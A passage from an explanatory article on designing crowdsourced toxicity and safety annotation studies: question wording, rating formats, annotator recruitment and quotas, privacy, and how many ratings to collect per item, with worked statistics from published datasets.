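In a prescriptive task, the requester should write the missing rules. They are harder to supply in a descriptive task. If the requester declared that criticism of an article is never toxic, the split over the "horrible" transition would disappear. But some of the three workers who called it toxic may really be put off by that sort of criticism, and the rule would erase their answer along with any confusion. Instructions for a descriptive task should specify what annotators are judging and leave the judgement to them. For the comment about vandals, the requester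 could ask separately how it treats the editor and how it treats the people it calls vandals.

Balayn and Bozzon assigned these causes by reading the comments. They didn't ask new workers clearer questions to see which splits disappeared. Their label for the lava comment is open to doubt, because the instructions didn't cover reported insults and part of that split may therefore be accidental too.

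### One vague question, rewritten twice

The Wikipedia instruction "Rate the toxicity of this comment" could become a descriptive question along these lines:

> Read the comment and the two messages before it. Imagine that the writer is addressing you. Would the comment make you want to leave the discussion? There is no right answer, so please give your own reaction rather than guessing what we or other people would say.

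The last sentence matters because of how crowd work is organised. Workers often assume that the requester knows more than they do, and Díaz and colleagues report that when something is unclear they tend to judge it from the requester's standpoint. Their answers may then agree because they have made the same guess. (Asking annotators to predict other people's answers can be useful, but it needs a separate question.)

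A prescriptive version has to take the decisions that the descriptive one leaves open:

> Does this comment break the rule below? Apply the rule even if you disagree with it. A comment breaks the rule if its writer insults or threatens a person or group, even if the comment also praises someone else. Harsh criticism of a text, swearing at nobody in particular, and reporting someone else's insult do not break the rule.

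Under this rule, the comment about vandals is a violation, and the comments about the transition, the lava and "this thing" are not. "Shush sweetie" is still undecided because the rule doesn't specify whether condescension is an insult. The requester would have to add a sentence about it, preferably with an example, and do the same for each further gap. For definitions of hate, Bhandari recommends a checklist from earlier research. It covers the groups the rule protects, their social status, who is speaking, what kind of negative reference counts, and what consequence it might have. A descriptive task doesn't have to define most of these precisely.

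### Yes or no, scales, and several questions

A yes-or-no question is quick to answer and its answers are easy to count, but each annotator has to choose their own cut-off. Two people who find a comment equally unpleasant can answer differently because one of them calls only threats "toxic". A scale with several steps lets both report mild unpleasantness, although they may still use the steps differently.

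A scale should measure one property. The Wikipedia scale runs from "hateful, aggressive, or disrespectful" to "polite, thoughtful, or helpful", so a comment that is both rude and helpful has no clear position on it. That may be why workers gave the complaint about the transition three "toxic" ratings and six "healthy" ones. Separate scales for rudeness and helpfulness would have let them record both.

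The requester also needs to know whether a score measures severity or the share of people who called a comment toxic. Bhandari notes that Perspective API was trained on the share, so a comment that three in ten annotators called toxic had a target score of 0.3. A comment that three people find vile and seven find harmless gets that score, but an average severity of 0.3 could also come from ten people who all find a comment slightly rude.

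Finer scales may produce more mistakes. Balayn and Bozzon used CrowdTruth, which scores each worker's reliability from patterns in everyone's ratings, and compared its scores with their own manual checks of 60 workers. The average squared difference between the two scores was 0.01 when they merged the Wikipedia ratings into toxic and not toxic, and 0.31 when they kept all five answers. They attributed the larger difference to workers making more errors and interpreting the labels in more ways. This is weak evidence against long scales, because they regrouped old ratings instead of asking anyone a simpler question. They also picked the 60 workers for having very high or very low CrowdTruth scores on the two-answer version, which favours that version.

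Psychologists who study offensive speech often ask each person several questions about the same text and average the answers. For toxicity, a requester might ask how insulting the comment is, how hostile it is, and how unwelcome it would make the annotator feel. Suppose each answer equals the person's real view plus a random slip with variance $\sigma^2$. If the slips are independent, the average of m answers contains a slip with variance

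$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

and the person's view is unchanged. Averaging one answer from each of m people shrinks the slips by the same factor, but it blends the people's views together as well. Several questions per item therefore reduce carelessness without outvoting anyone, as long as the questions really do measure the same thing. The price is m answers from each annotator, and bored annotators may start to repeat themselves, so that their slips are no longer independent.

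### When more than one answer is reasonable

All these formats assume that an annotator has one answer to give. But an annotator may think "Shush sweetie" is toxic between strangers and harmless between friends, and that the question doesn't specify which applies. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this *rating indeterminacy* in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the revised version of their paper on language models as judges. A *forced choice* makes the annotator pick one answer anyway. The alternative is to ask for a *response set*, which is every answer the annotator considers reasonable.

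Their model shows what a forced choice loses. For a yes-or-no question there are three possible response sets: only "toxic", only "not toxic", or both. Let a be the share of annotators who accept only "toxic" and c the share who accept both. If people in the second group choose "toxic" with probability f when they have to pick, then

$$P(\text{forced answer is “toxic”}) = a + f c$$

The requester observes the left-hand side of the equation and wants to know a and c, but many combinations of a and c fit the observed value. In each row of this table, f is 0.5, meaning that half of the forced answers are "toxic".

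| Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept both | Consider "toxic" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 35% | 35% | 30% | 65% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The crowd in the top row is split into two camps, while everyone in the bottom row agrees that the comment could be read either way. A platform might treat these comments very differently, but it could not tell them apart by collecting more forced ratings. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model, forced answers reveal the response sets only if the task has an option for every set. For a yes-or-no question, that means adding a "maybe" option and telling annotators to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

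Without that instruction, "maybe" can also mean "slightly" or "I don't understand the comment". Requesters can also lose distinctions between answers when they combine them. Kraus and Kroll asked 80 people whether questions to a chatbot called for a subjective or value-based answer, offered "yes", "maybe" and "no", and averaged the responses as 1, 2 and 3. An average of 2 could come from a group that all said "maybe" or from one split evenly between "yes" and "no". The public Civil Comments data puts "not toxic" and "hard to say" in a single category, so annotators who were unsure are counted as having judged the comment not toxic.

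Guerdan and colleagues tested whether forced choices lead to bad decisions when developers choose a language model to replace human raters. They had each model rate the same items ten times in each of the two formats. The models differed widely in how they handled a forced choice. On one task, judging whether a summary was fluent, a model that gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one with a probability of about 0.1 to 0.53, depending on the model. In the final version of the paper, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, judge models selected by the usual checks against forced human answers performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

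The first version of the paper found a gap of 34% on toxicity among five models. A revision with eight models found a gap of 30%, and the usual check ranked the best judge, Mistral Small, second from last. Developers have long since replaced these models, but newer ones could differ from people in the same way.

The size of the loss is less certain than the reasoning behind it, because the existing datasets held only forced human answers and the researchers had to assume how often people would have accepted a second one. They tried values within the range they had measured for the models. The usual checks did worse as the assumed value rose, so forced choices do little harm if people seldom see two reasonable answers.

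Response sets take annotators more effort, so a requester may not want them for a whole dataset. In the same experiments, about 100 pairs of a forced answer and a response set were enough to correct the remaining forced answers almost as well as full information would have. Requesters who have only forced answers should compare a model with the label distribution instead of the majority label. That worked nearly as well as response sets until the assumed probability of accepting a second answer reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

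### Comparing two comments at a time

Requesters can avoid private cut-offs altogether by showing two comments and asking which is more toxic. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, turn such comparisons into scores with the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players. Every comment starts with the same score. For comments A and B with current scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, the system predicts the probability that an annotator will pick A:

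$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After the annotator answers, A's score changes by $k(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 if the annotator picked A and 0 if not, $E_A$ is the predicted probability of picking A, and $k$ sets the step size. B's score changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If A has 200 points and B has -200, $E_A$ is 0.91. With $k = 32$, A gains about 3 points if the annotator picks it and loses about 29 if the annotator picks B, because a surprising answer carries more information.

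The researchers compared this method with majority vote in a simulation. They gave 512 items a true score each and created 100 artificial raters, who varied in how they perceived the items and in their cut-offs for answering yes. Majority vote used three yes-or-no votes per item, and the comparison method used random comparisons. They scored each method by F1, which is high when a method finds most of the positive items and raises few false alarms. Comparisons had a larger advantage the more the raters' cut-offs differed. When the raters differed in how they perceived the items, or when some were spammers, the two methods did equally well for the same number of tasks, and comparisons did better only if the requester bought more of them. When most raters were prejudiced against some feature of an item, comparisons reproduced the prejudice, whereas majority vote amplified it.

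The simulation suits the method in one respect, because it counted an item as positive if its true score was above average, which is what Elo scores show. In a sample of Wikipedia comments, where few are attacks, a comment can be more toxic than average and still be harmless. A requester who needs to know which comments are toxic, and not just which are more toxic than others, would also have to ask some ordinary questions to find where on the ranking toxicity begins.

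The usual objection to pairwise comparisons is cost, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of items. Narimanzadeh and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare 41 Twitter conversations about climate change and say which showed more disagreement. Two workers judged each of the 820 pairs at $0.20 per judgement, for a total of $328. By re-running the scoring on random subsets, the researchers found that the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grew in proportion to N log N. At that rate, going from 41 items to 4,100 would require about 224 times as many comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would require more than 10,000 times as many. They measured accuracy against the scores from all 1,640 comparisons, so the experiment shows how quickly the ranking settles, but not whether it is better than a majority vote.

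The main limitation for preserving disagreement is that the output is still one ranking. The researchers assume that opinions about an item cluster around a single peak, and they treat the population's average as the truth. If 70% of annotators find A more toxic than B and 30% find the reverse, A ranks higher and the ranking doesn't show the minority's order. Comparisons also discard differences that a descriptive study may want to keep. Someone who would tolerate both comments can give the same answer as someone who would be driven away by either, so the format removes real differences in tolerance along with arbitrary differences in how people use the word "toxic".

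### Signs of bad wording in a pilot

Kraus and Kroll advise requesters to run a small pilot and check whether each disagreement comes from a mistake, could be resolved by a clearer instruction, or depends on personal judgement. If annotators disagree mostly about one kind of comment, such as quoted insults or swearing without a target, the instructions probably lack a rule or definition they need. If some annotators' short explanations are about the writer and others' are about a person the writer mentions, they are answering different questions, which suggests that the wording is unclear. Frequent use of "can't tell" suggests that annotators need more context.

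In a prescriptive pilot, low agreement is a warning. If annotators with the policy agree no more than people giving their own opinions, as happened in Röttger and colleagues' control group, the policy isn't guiding them. In a descriptive pilot, low agreement may be the finding, and rewording the question until agreement rises may remove the differences the study was meant to record.

The most direct way to test whether a question's wording contributes to disagreement is to randomly assign annotators to the old or new wording and have both groups rate the same comments. If annotators disagree less when the requester adds context, the missing context caused at least part of the original disagreement. The comparison should cover groups of similar comments, because with 20 annotators per version, the share who call a single comment toxic can easily differ by 20 percentage points by chance.

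Requesters should also check the wording before they blame the workers. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of crowd workers reported having work rejected or not being paid, and they note that unclear instructions are often the reason. If many people in a pilot fail the same test question, the problem is more likely to be the question than the workers.

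## Choosing and recruiting the annotators

A label distribution describes the people who produced it. If three in ten crowd workers call a comment toxic, a forum's moderators can apply that figure to their own readers only if the workers resemble the readers in the characteristics that affect the judgement. Balayn and Bozzon therefore advise requesters to decide whose opinions the data should represent before collecting any ratings. Requesters should also write down which characteristics of those people matter and what mix of annotators would reflect them.

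The Wikipedia toxicity project recruited whoever took the job. Of its roughly 3,500 workers, 1,862 were aged 18 to 30 and only 30 were over 60. If everyone rated equally often, only about 8% of the comments would have a rating from a worker over 60, and about 0.3% would have two. Researchers therefore can't tell from the data how older readers see a particular comment. Collecting more ratings from the same pool would hardly help, because a requester would have to buy about 117 per comment to get an average of one from this age group.

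An unbalanced pool of annotators can also hide a model's faults. Balayn and Bozzon point out that a model that performs poorly for dissenting workers will look unbiased if the test data comes only from workers who nearly always agree with the majority.

### Choosing attributes

Age, gender and education are the characteristics usually considered, partly because psychologists have linked them to judgements of toxicity and partly because they are easy to ask about. They may not be the most informative. The Stanford toxicity data contains ratings of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan by 17,280 people in the United States, who also answered questions about their beliefs and experiences. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* estimates how each characteristic changes the odds that a person will rate a random comment as toxic, with the others held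 constant.

| Participant | Compared with | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Says religion is very important | Says it is not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.13 |
| Woman | Man | 0.95 (not significant) |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 |

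If a person for whom religion is unimportant rates 20% of comments as toxic, someone whose odds are 1.84 times as high would rate about 32% as toxic. A requester who set quotas only for gender and race would have left to chance how important religion was to the annotators. The figures on past harassment are less certain because participants answered those questions after the rating task, and the task may have influenced what they remembered or counted as toxic.

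Annotators could also be recruited by cultural background. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 records for safety datasets that reported both the demographics and geographic background of their annotators, and found eight. They recommend quotas based on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which uses the World Values Survey to place countries on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values. For an annotator's own background, they prefer country of birth or longest residence to current residence, since a recent migrant may not share the values of the new country. They trust nationality less, because a worker with two passports may report whichever one earns higher pay.

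### Setting quotas

A quota fixes how many annotators the requester will accept from each group. Setting quotas on several attributes at once quickly multiplies the number of groups to fill. DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 AI-generated images with the prompts that produced them, has quotas for two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups, which makes 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 cells. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited 23 to 25 people for each cell and paid them $22.50 each, or about $16,000 in total before platform fees. Dividing every cell by the four quadrants of the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map as well would have made 120 cells, which would have cost about $65,000 to fill at the same rate. None of the eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues reviewed has quotas for all four of culture, age, gender and ethnicity.

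Setting minimums and maximums for one attribute at a time is cheaper than setting quotas for combinations of attributes. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions to annotate the 4,554 comments in their *D3CODE* dataset. In each region they aimed for at least 500 people, with at most 60% men, at most 60% women, at most 60% aged 18 to 30, and at least 15% aged 50 or over. Such limits prevent an extreme imbalance in any one attribute but don't control combinations, so a region could meet all of them and still have hardly any women over 50.

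The requester also has to choose between a balanced pool and a proportional one. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a platform's users, and 80% of its members find a comment toxic, compared with 20% of everyone else. In a proportional pool, 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of annotators would find the comment toxic. In a pool drawn half from the group and half from everyone else, 50% would. The balanced pool gives a better estimate of the group's view because it contains five times as many of the group's members as a proportional pool of the same size. But to use it to describe all the platform's users, the requester has to weight each group's answers by its share of those users.

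### Recruiting

To fill a quota, the requester must know annotators' attributes before they start work. Some platforms, such as Prolific, already hold this information, and Rastogi and colleagues used Prolific to fill their 30 cells. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues ran a short screening survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, then invited a racially and politically mixed group to the main task. The Stanford researchers instead opened their survey to any US worker with an approval rating of at least 95%. Their sample had roughly equal numbers of men and women, but only 3% of participants were 65 or older.

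A project can miss its recruitment quotas despite a determined effort. In D3CODE, people aged 50 or over made up 13% of the annotators from Latin America and 10% of those from sub-Saharan Africa, short of the 15% minimum. A region can also meet its quota while one of its countries is unbalanced. More than two-thirds of the Chinese annotators were aged 30 to 50, compared with less than half in every other country. They also gave unusually low offensiveness ratings, and researchers can't use the data to fully separate national norms from the peculiarities of that pool.

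A study's design can leave some people out. Davani and colleagues accepted only people who reported a high level of English, so their Egyptian annotators represent Egyptians who read English well and join online survey panels. They set no quota for non-binary people because asking about non-binary gender could endanger annotators in many countries. They also excluded "I do not understand this message" answers from their main analyses, which discarded slightly more ratings from women and people over 50, who chose that answer more often than men and younger people.

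Pay also affects who takes part, as Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) note in their review of crowd work in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*. Annotators in the Stanford survey earned $1 for a task that took a median of 13 minutes, or about $4.60 an hour, while DIVE's annotators earned about $36 an hour. The Stanford annotators earned about 5 cents per item and DIVE's earned 45 cents, although DIVE's also answered several questions about each image. A low rate may be enough to fill a large general pool but not a cell of people who have many better-paid options.

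### Deciding who rates what

After recruiting the annotators, the requester has to assign them items. In a *fully crossed* design, every annotator rates every item. In a *batched* design, the requester divides the items into sets and gives each set to a few people. In a *nested* design, each group of annotators rates items that no other group sees. Large projects often mix these designs by giving each person only some of the items but having every group cover all of them.

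| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Items per person | Ratings per item | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 350 | 123 | 350 | 123 | Fully crossed |
| Stanford toxicity data | 107,620 | 17,280 | 20 per survey | 5 | Batched |
| D3CODE | 4,554 | 4,309 | 40, including 5 test questions | at least 24 | At least three people per region for every item |
| DIVE | 1,000 | 637 | about 50 | about 32 | Each of 30 groups divides up the items |

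DICES-350 contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, planned to recruit equal numbers of annotators for each of the 12 combinations of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. All 123 annotators rated all 350 conversations on 16 safety criteria, so researchers can compare any two people or groups on a single conversation. Removing annotators also leaves every conversation with the same set of raters. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 people for poor work, and every conversation still had ratings from the remaining 104. The final pool was less balanced than planned, with 49 members of Generation Z, 28 millennials and 27 older people.

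Having every annotator rate every item becomes impractical as the number of items grows. At the pace of the Stanford survey, one person would need more than a thousand hours to rate all 107,620 comments. Balayn and Bozzon consider it impossible to keep the same crowd workers for the whole of a large dataset, so the requester has to replace those who leave with people who have the same attributes.

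In the Stanford data, the same five people rated all 20 comments in a batch. A researcher can therefore compare those five with one another, but not with people who rated another batch. Five ratings for every comment require about 26,900 completed surveys, so many of the 17,280 participants must have taken part more than once. If the requester assigns batches at random, the researcher can still compare groups across the whole dataset, because differences between batches average out.

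A varied pool of annotators does not guarantee varied ratings for each comment. LGBTQ+ people made up 16% of the Stanford participants. If five people were drawn at random to rate each batch of 20 comments, about 42% of batches would have no LGBTQ+ rater. Sap and colleagues avoided this problem in a study of 571 posts by setting a quota for each post. Every post had ratings from two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black annotators.

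Chance imbalances in small batches can also look like group differences. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reports that Hindu annotators in one hate speech dataset seemed to react differently to posts with many misspellings, slang terms and non-Latin characters. Inspection showed that those posts happened to have more Hindu annotators than other posts, and that the annotators tended to rate them as not hateful. A model trained on the data could learn this coincidence as if it were a cultural pattern.

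D3CODE and DIVE prevent such coincidences by spreading every group over the items. In DIVE, the members of each of the 30 cells divided the 1,000 images among themselves, and the average cell covered 936 of them. A typical image therefore has one rating from almost every cell. That is enough to compare about 16 women with 16 men on one image, but a single Black woman from Generation Z can't show how others like her see it. (The number of ratings such comparisons need is a separate calculation.)

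Nested designs suit items that only one group can judge. CulturalFrames, one of the datasets in Saakyan and colleagues' review, asks people from each culture to rate their own set of images. The price is that differences between groups become mixed up with differences between items. Suppose each rating is the sum of a general average, the annotator's severity u, the item's own toxicity v and some noise. If group A and group B rate different items, the difference between their average ratings is

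$$\bar{H}_A - \bar{H}_B = (\bar{u}_A - \bar{u}_B) + (\bar{v}_A - \bar{v}_B) + \text{noise}$$

When both groups rate the same items, the second bracketed term is zero. In a nested design, where each group rates different items, it isn't, and you can't tell from the ratings alone whether group A was harsher or had worse material. Saakyan and colleagues therefore had to leave CulturalFrames out of their comparison of how different cultures see the same item.

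The same problem can arise by accident. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, mapped which of 23 annotators had labelled the same tweets in a dataset about moral values, and found clusters of annotators with few or no tweets in common. They could compare people within a cluster but couldn't place all 23 on one scale. A requester can avoid this by giving everyone a small shared set of items in addition to their own.

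### How far demographics explain ratings

Demographic quotas are worth their cost only if the groups judge items differently. Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, examined this in the Wikipedia data. For each attribute, they calculated the share of each group's ratings that were "toxic", using only comments that both groups had rated.

| Attribute | Lower rate | Higher rate | Gap in percentage points |
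|---|---|---|---|
| First language | Not English: 11.8% | English: 16.9% | 5.1 |
| Gender | Men: 12.1% | Women: 16.4% | 4.3 |
| Education | Bachelor's degree or higher: 12.6% | Below: 15.2% | 2.6 |
| Age | Under 30: 12.5% | Over 30: 15.1% | 2.6 |

Raw gaps between groups can come from a few very active workers or from a correlated attribute. Liu and colleagues therefore also ran an analysis that counts each annotator once and considers age, gender, education and language together. They treated majority votes as correct and measured how often each annotator identified toxic comments as toxic and harmless comments as harmless. Age and gender significantly affected both measures. Education affected neither, although its raw gap was as large as the one for age, and language had only a weak effect on identifying harmless comments. Because the majority votes come from a pool that leans young and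 male, this analysis measures how far annotators depart from that pool's norm, not how well they judge toxicity.

In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) found that 25 of the 28 possible pairs of regions in D3CODE differed significantly in how offensive annotators found the comments. The differences were small, though. On a scale from 0 to 4, the largest gap was between the Arab region, which averaged 1.19, and the region that includes China, which averaged 0.80. The standard deviation of the ratings within each of these regions was more than three times that gap. Region explained 0.7% of the variation in ratings and country 2.9%, while differences between individuals explained 39.5%. Some of that 39.5% probably reflects different uses of the scale rather than different views of the comments, but where someone lives is still a weak predictor of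 how they will rate.

Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier study with crowd workers in 50 countries, whose ratings of hateful comments varied more between individuals than between countries.

The pattern in DIVE is similar. For a randomly chosen woman and man, the probability that the woman would rate an image as more personally harmful than the man would was 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black compared with White annotators, and 0.503 for Generation Z compared with Generation X. All three differences were statistically significant, but the last is too small to matter in practice.

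Saakyan and colleagues estimated how severe each annotator was overall in their eight datasets, then checked how much of the variation in severity the available demographics (age, gender and usually ethnicity) could explain. Demographics explained about 5% on average. Cultural background also explained about 5%, and most of that remained after accounting for demographics. These attributes therefore did not explain about nine-tenths of the variation between annotators.

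### Differences that averages hide

Overall severity is a crude measure, because a group can be harsher about some items and more lenient about others. Sap and colleagues found that conservative annotators rated anti-Black posts as less offensive than liberal annotators did, but rated posts in African American English as more offensive. In a dataset with both kinds of post, these differences could cancel out and make it seem that politics had no effect on the ratings.

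Maurer and colleagues looked for such patterns in four datasets on harmful language. Their statistical model included up to 19 annotator attributes, more than 300 properties of the text, and combinations of the two, and it shrank small or uncertain effects towards zero. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no attribute had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations did. In one, the number of hateful words had little effect on younger annotators' ratings and a larger effect on older annotators' ratings. In the other, older conservatives gave lower hate ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. The method is cautious, so an effect that it removed may still exist.

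These concentrated differences can change labels. Rastogi and colleagues simulated safety checks in which five people from one ethnic group and five from outside it rated each image. Of the 450 images about bias, the South Asian, Latino and Black groups would each probably have flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the others would have passed as safe, even though the average differences between groups were small.

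Saakyan and colleagues estimated that, in most of the datasets, roughly 10% of items were unsafe according to only one of the four cultural quadrants. One comment began "Disgusting!" and attacked the Roman Catholic Church. Among annotators from countries with high self-expression values, all five from traditional countries found it offensive, but none of the eight from secular countries did. The 10% figure depends on a low threshold, since it counts any item that was more likely than not to be unsafe for just one quadrant. When the researchers required a probability above 70%, the figure fell to about 3%.

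### Beliefs and individual identity

Beliefs can predict ratings better than demographics. Sap and colleagues asked 641 people to rate 15 posts, five of which were anti-Black, and then complete questionnaires about their attitudes. One questionnaire measured racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists. People with higher scores rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive, with a correlation of -0.51, which corresponds to about 26% of the variation in people's average ratings. Black participants rated these posts at 3.85 out of 5 on average and White participants at 3.59, a difference that accounts for about 1% of the variation.

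The comparison somewhat overstates how strongly beliefs are associated with ratings, because one of the posts was "Anti-Black racism isn't that big of a deal", and rating it is close to answering the questionnaire again. In the larger study of 571 posts, where 173 people answered a shortened questionnaire, the association remained but had weaker statistical support.

Other attitudes also affect how people label. Hettiachchi and colleagues had 109 people label misogynistic tweets and found that political leaning, personality and sexist attitudes all significantly affected how much they labelled as hate speech. In D3CODE, annotators who cared more than their compatriots about protecting others from harm gave higher offensiveness ratings, but a country's average score on this value had no significant effect.

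A person's own past ratings seem to be an even better guide than their demographic group. The Stanford researchers adjusted the cut-off at which Perspective API would flag a comment. Accuracy improved by 22% when they chose a cut-off for each demographic group, and by 86% when they chose one for each person. They had only twenty ratings from which to estimate each personal cut-off, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

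Ren and colleagues tested a more elaborate method on the 35,108 tweets about moral values. They added a layer to BERT that learns how each annotator tends to label, then predicted individual labels for tweets not used in training. The average F1 score was 62.6 without the layer, 66.8 when the layer learned only which answers each person favoured, and 72.8 when it could also learn how each person responded to different content. They didn't compare this with a model given only demographics, but they cite 2025 research in which the benefit of adding annotator information often came from learning individual habits rather than patterns shared by a group. The method needs a lot of data from each person. The annotators in this dataset labelled more than 5,000 tweets each on average, compared with 20 items per survey in the Stanford data.

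### What quotas can secure, and what they cost in privacy

A quota can guarantee enough annotators from a group to compare them with others, but not that they are typical of the group. When Maurer and colleagues randomly split the D3CODE annotators into two halves with similar demographics, only about half of the effects they found appeared in both. Another requester who filled the same quotas with new people should expect some different patterns. A minority recruited through a quota can also still be outvoted if the requester keeps only the majority label.

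Quotas are most useful where the requester has reason to expect groups to rate items differently. Maurer and colleagues suggest that posts with slurs against women should be rated by many women of different backgrounds, while items that nobody disputes may need no special recruitment. Recruiting more people from the targeted group also exposes that group to more abuse, so annotators need a clear warning and an easy way to skip an item. DIVE kept each image hidden until the annotator chose to see it. Demographics leave many differences between annotators unexplained. For those, asking a few questions about relevant beliefs and experiences and giving each annotator an anonymous identifier will probably be more informative than adding more quota cells.

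Every recorded attribute also makes an annotator easier to identify. D3CODE has only one annotator from the Indian cultural region whose recorded gender is neither man nor woman. Anyone who knew that this person had taken part could find their ratings, age group, social status and moral values in the data. The Stanford and DICES researchers let people decline any demographic question, which protects them but leaves gaps. Maurer and colleagues could use only 10,958 of the 17,280 Stanford annotators after removing those with missing or contradictory answers and applying other filters.

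Balayn and Bozzon recommend collecting more attributes than the first analysis needs, because the requester may be unable to find the same workers again. However, collecting more attributes reduces workers' privacy, especially in small groups. A reasonable compromise is to ask only about attributes that a planned comparison will use, record age in bands, and merge categories with only a few people before sharing the data.

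## How many ratings to collect per item

A requester with a fixed budget can buy a few ratings for many items or many ratings for a few. Among existing datasets, HateXplain has 3 ratings per post, the Wikipedia data about 10 per comment, and DICES-350 has 123 per conversation. Some researchers who have studied the choice recommend a single rating per item, while others often recommend more than ten, mostly because they are answering different questions. The difference is easier to see after working out what can be learned about one comment from K ratings.

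### How precisely K ratings measure one comment

Suppose a share p of a large pool of annotators would call a comment toxic. The requester asks K of them, chosen at random, and records the share who say "toxic". This observed share will usually miss p by some amount, and the *standard error* is the typical size of the miss. To calculate it, score each "toxic" rating as 1 and every other rating as 0. One such score has a variance of p(1 - p), and averaging K independent scores divides the variance by K. The standard error is the square root of the result:

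$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

For a comment that 30% of the pool finds toxic, this gives:

| Ratings (K) | Standard error | Chance that nobody says "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 3% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.05 | practically 0 |

With five ratings, about one in six of these comments gets no toxic rating and so looks uncontroversial. Storing the ratings separately doesn't help, because no one who would object was asked. Halving the standard error takes four times as many ratings.

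Solving the formula for K gives the number of ratings needed for a target precision, K = p(1 - p) / SE². K is largest at p = 0.5, so that is the safe value to assume. A standard error of 0.1 then requires 0.25 / 0.01 = 25 ratings. A requester who wants the same precision for each of six groups needs 25 ratings from every group, or 150 per item.

Comparing two groups requires even more ratings, because both groups' errors affect the difference. With 25 ratings per group, the standard error of the difference is √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14. The groups would have to differ by about 28 percentage points on a comment for the difference to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for treating it as more than chance. Reducing this standard error to 0.1 requires 50 ratings per group.

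By this standard, DICES-350 has enough annotators to estimate how each of its three age groups sees a single conversation, since the smallest group has 27 members after exclusions. It has too few to do this for combinations of age and ethnicity. The 104 remaining annotators average fewer than nine per combination, which gives a standard error of about 0.17.

### What 10,000 ratings buy

Suppose annotators earn $15 an hour and take 30 seconds per comment, a little less than in the Stanford survey. Each rating then costs 12.5 cents, and 10,000 ratings cost $1,250 before platform fees. The requester could spend this on 2,000 comments with 5 ratings each, 500 with 20, or 100 with 100.

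More ratings per comment give a better estimate for each comment but a worse one for the whole collection. Let b be the variance of the toxic share from one comment to another, and w the average variance of the ratings within a comment. If each rating comes from a different person, the average toxic share across the dataset has a standard error of

$$SE_{\text{average}} = \sqrt{\frac{b}{N} + \frac{w}{NK}}$$

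All three designs have the same NK, so they differ only in the first term, which shrinks as N grows. The table assumes b = 0.06 and w = 0.15, which are plausible if 30% of all ratings are "toxic". Its last column assumes that finding and preparing a comment costs $1.

| Design | Standard error for one comment (p = 0.3) | Standard error for the dataset average | Cost of preparing comments |
|---|---|---|---|
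| 2,000 × 5 | 0.20 | 0.007 | $2,000 |
| 500 × 20 | 0.10 | 0.012 | $500 |
| 100 × 100 | 0.05 | 0.025 | $100 |

A small N also leaves out rare material. If one comment in a hundred contains a coded slur, a set of 2,000 will include about 20 such comments. A set of 100 will include one on average and has a 37% chance of including none. At 150 ratings per item for six groups, the budget covers only 66 comments.

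### Another label or another item

*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) was among the first papers to study this choice systematically. A requester who wants to train a classifier can pay for a new item and its label, or only for another label on an item already in the dataset. In the paper's model, each item has one true label, and each worker gives it with some fixed probability. A majority vote is more reliable than a single label if that probability is above 0.5 and less reliable if it is below.

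"Get Another Label?" (Sheng et al., 2008) reports experiments that used 12 datasets with known answers, flipped some of the labels at random and trained decision trees on them. When labels were noisy, buying repeated labels sometimes produced a better classifier than labelling new items, even if the new items were free. Once new items had a cost, labelling every item several times often worked considerably better than labelling each once. For toxicity, the better choice depends on what the items cost. Comments from a public forum cost almost nothing to collect, but a conversation in which someone tries to provoke a chatbot can cost much more to produce than to rate.

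Sheng and colleagues treated disagreement as error but recognised that majority voting discards information about uncertainty. They suggested training the classifier on a weighted copy of each item for every different label it had received, an early form of soft-label training.

### The case for one rating per item

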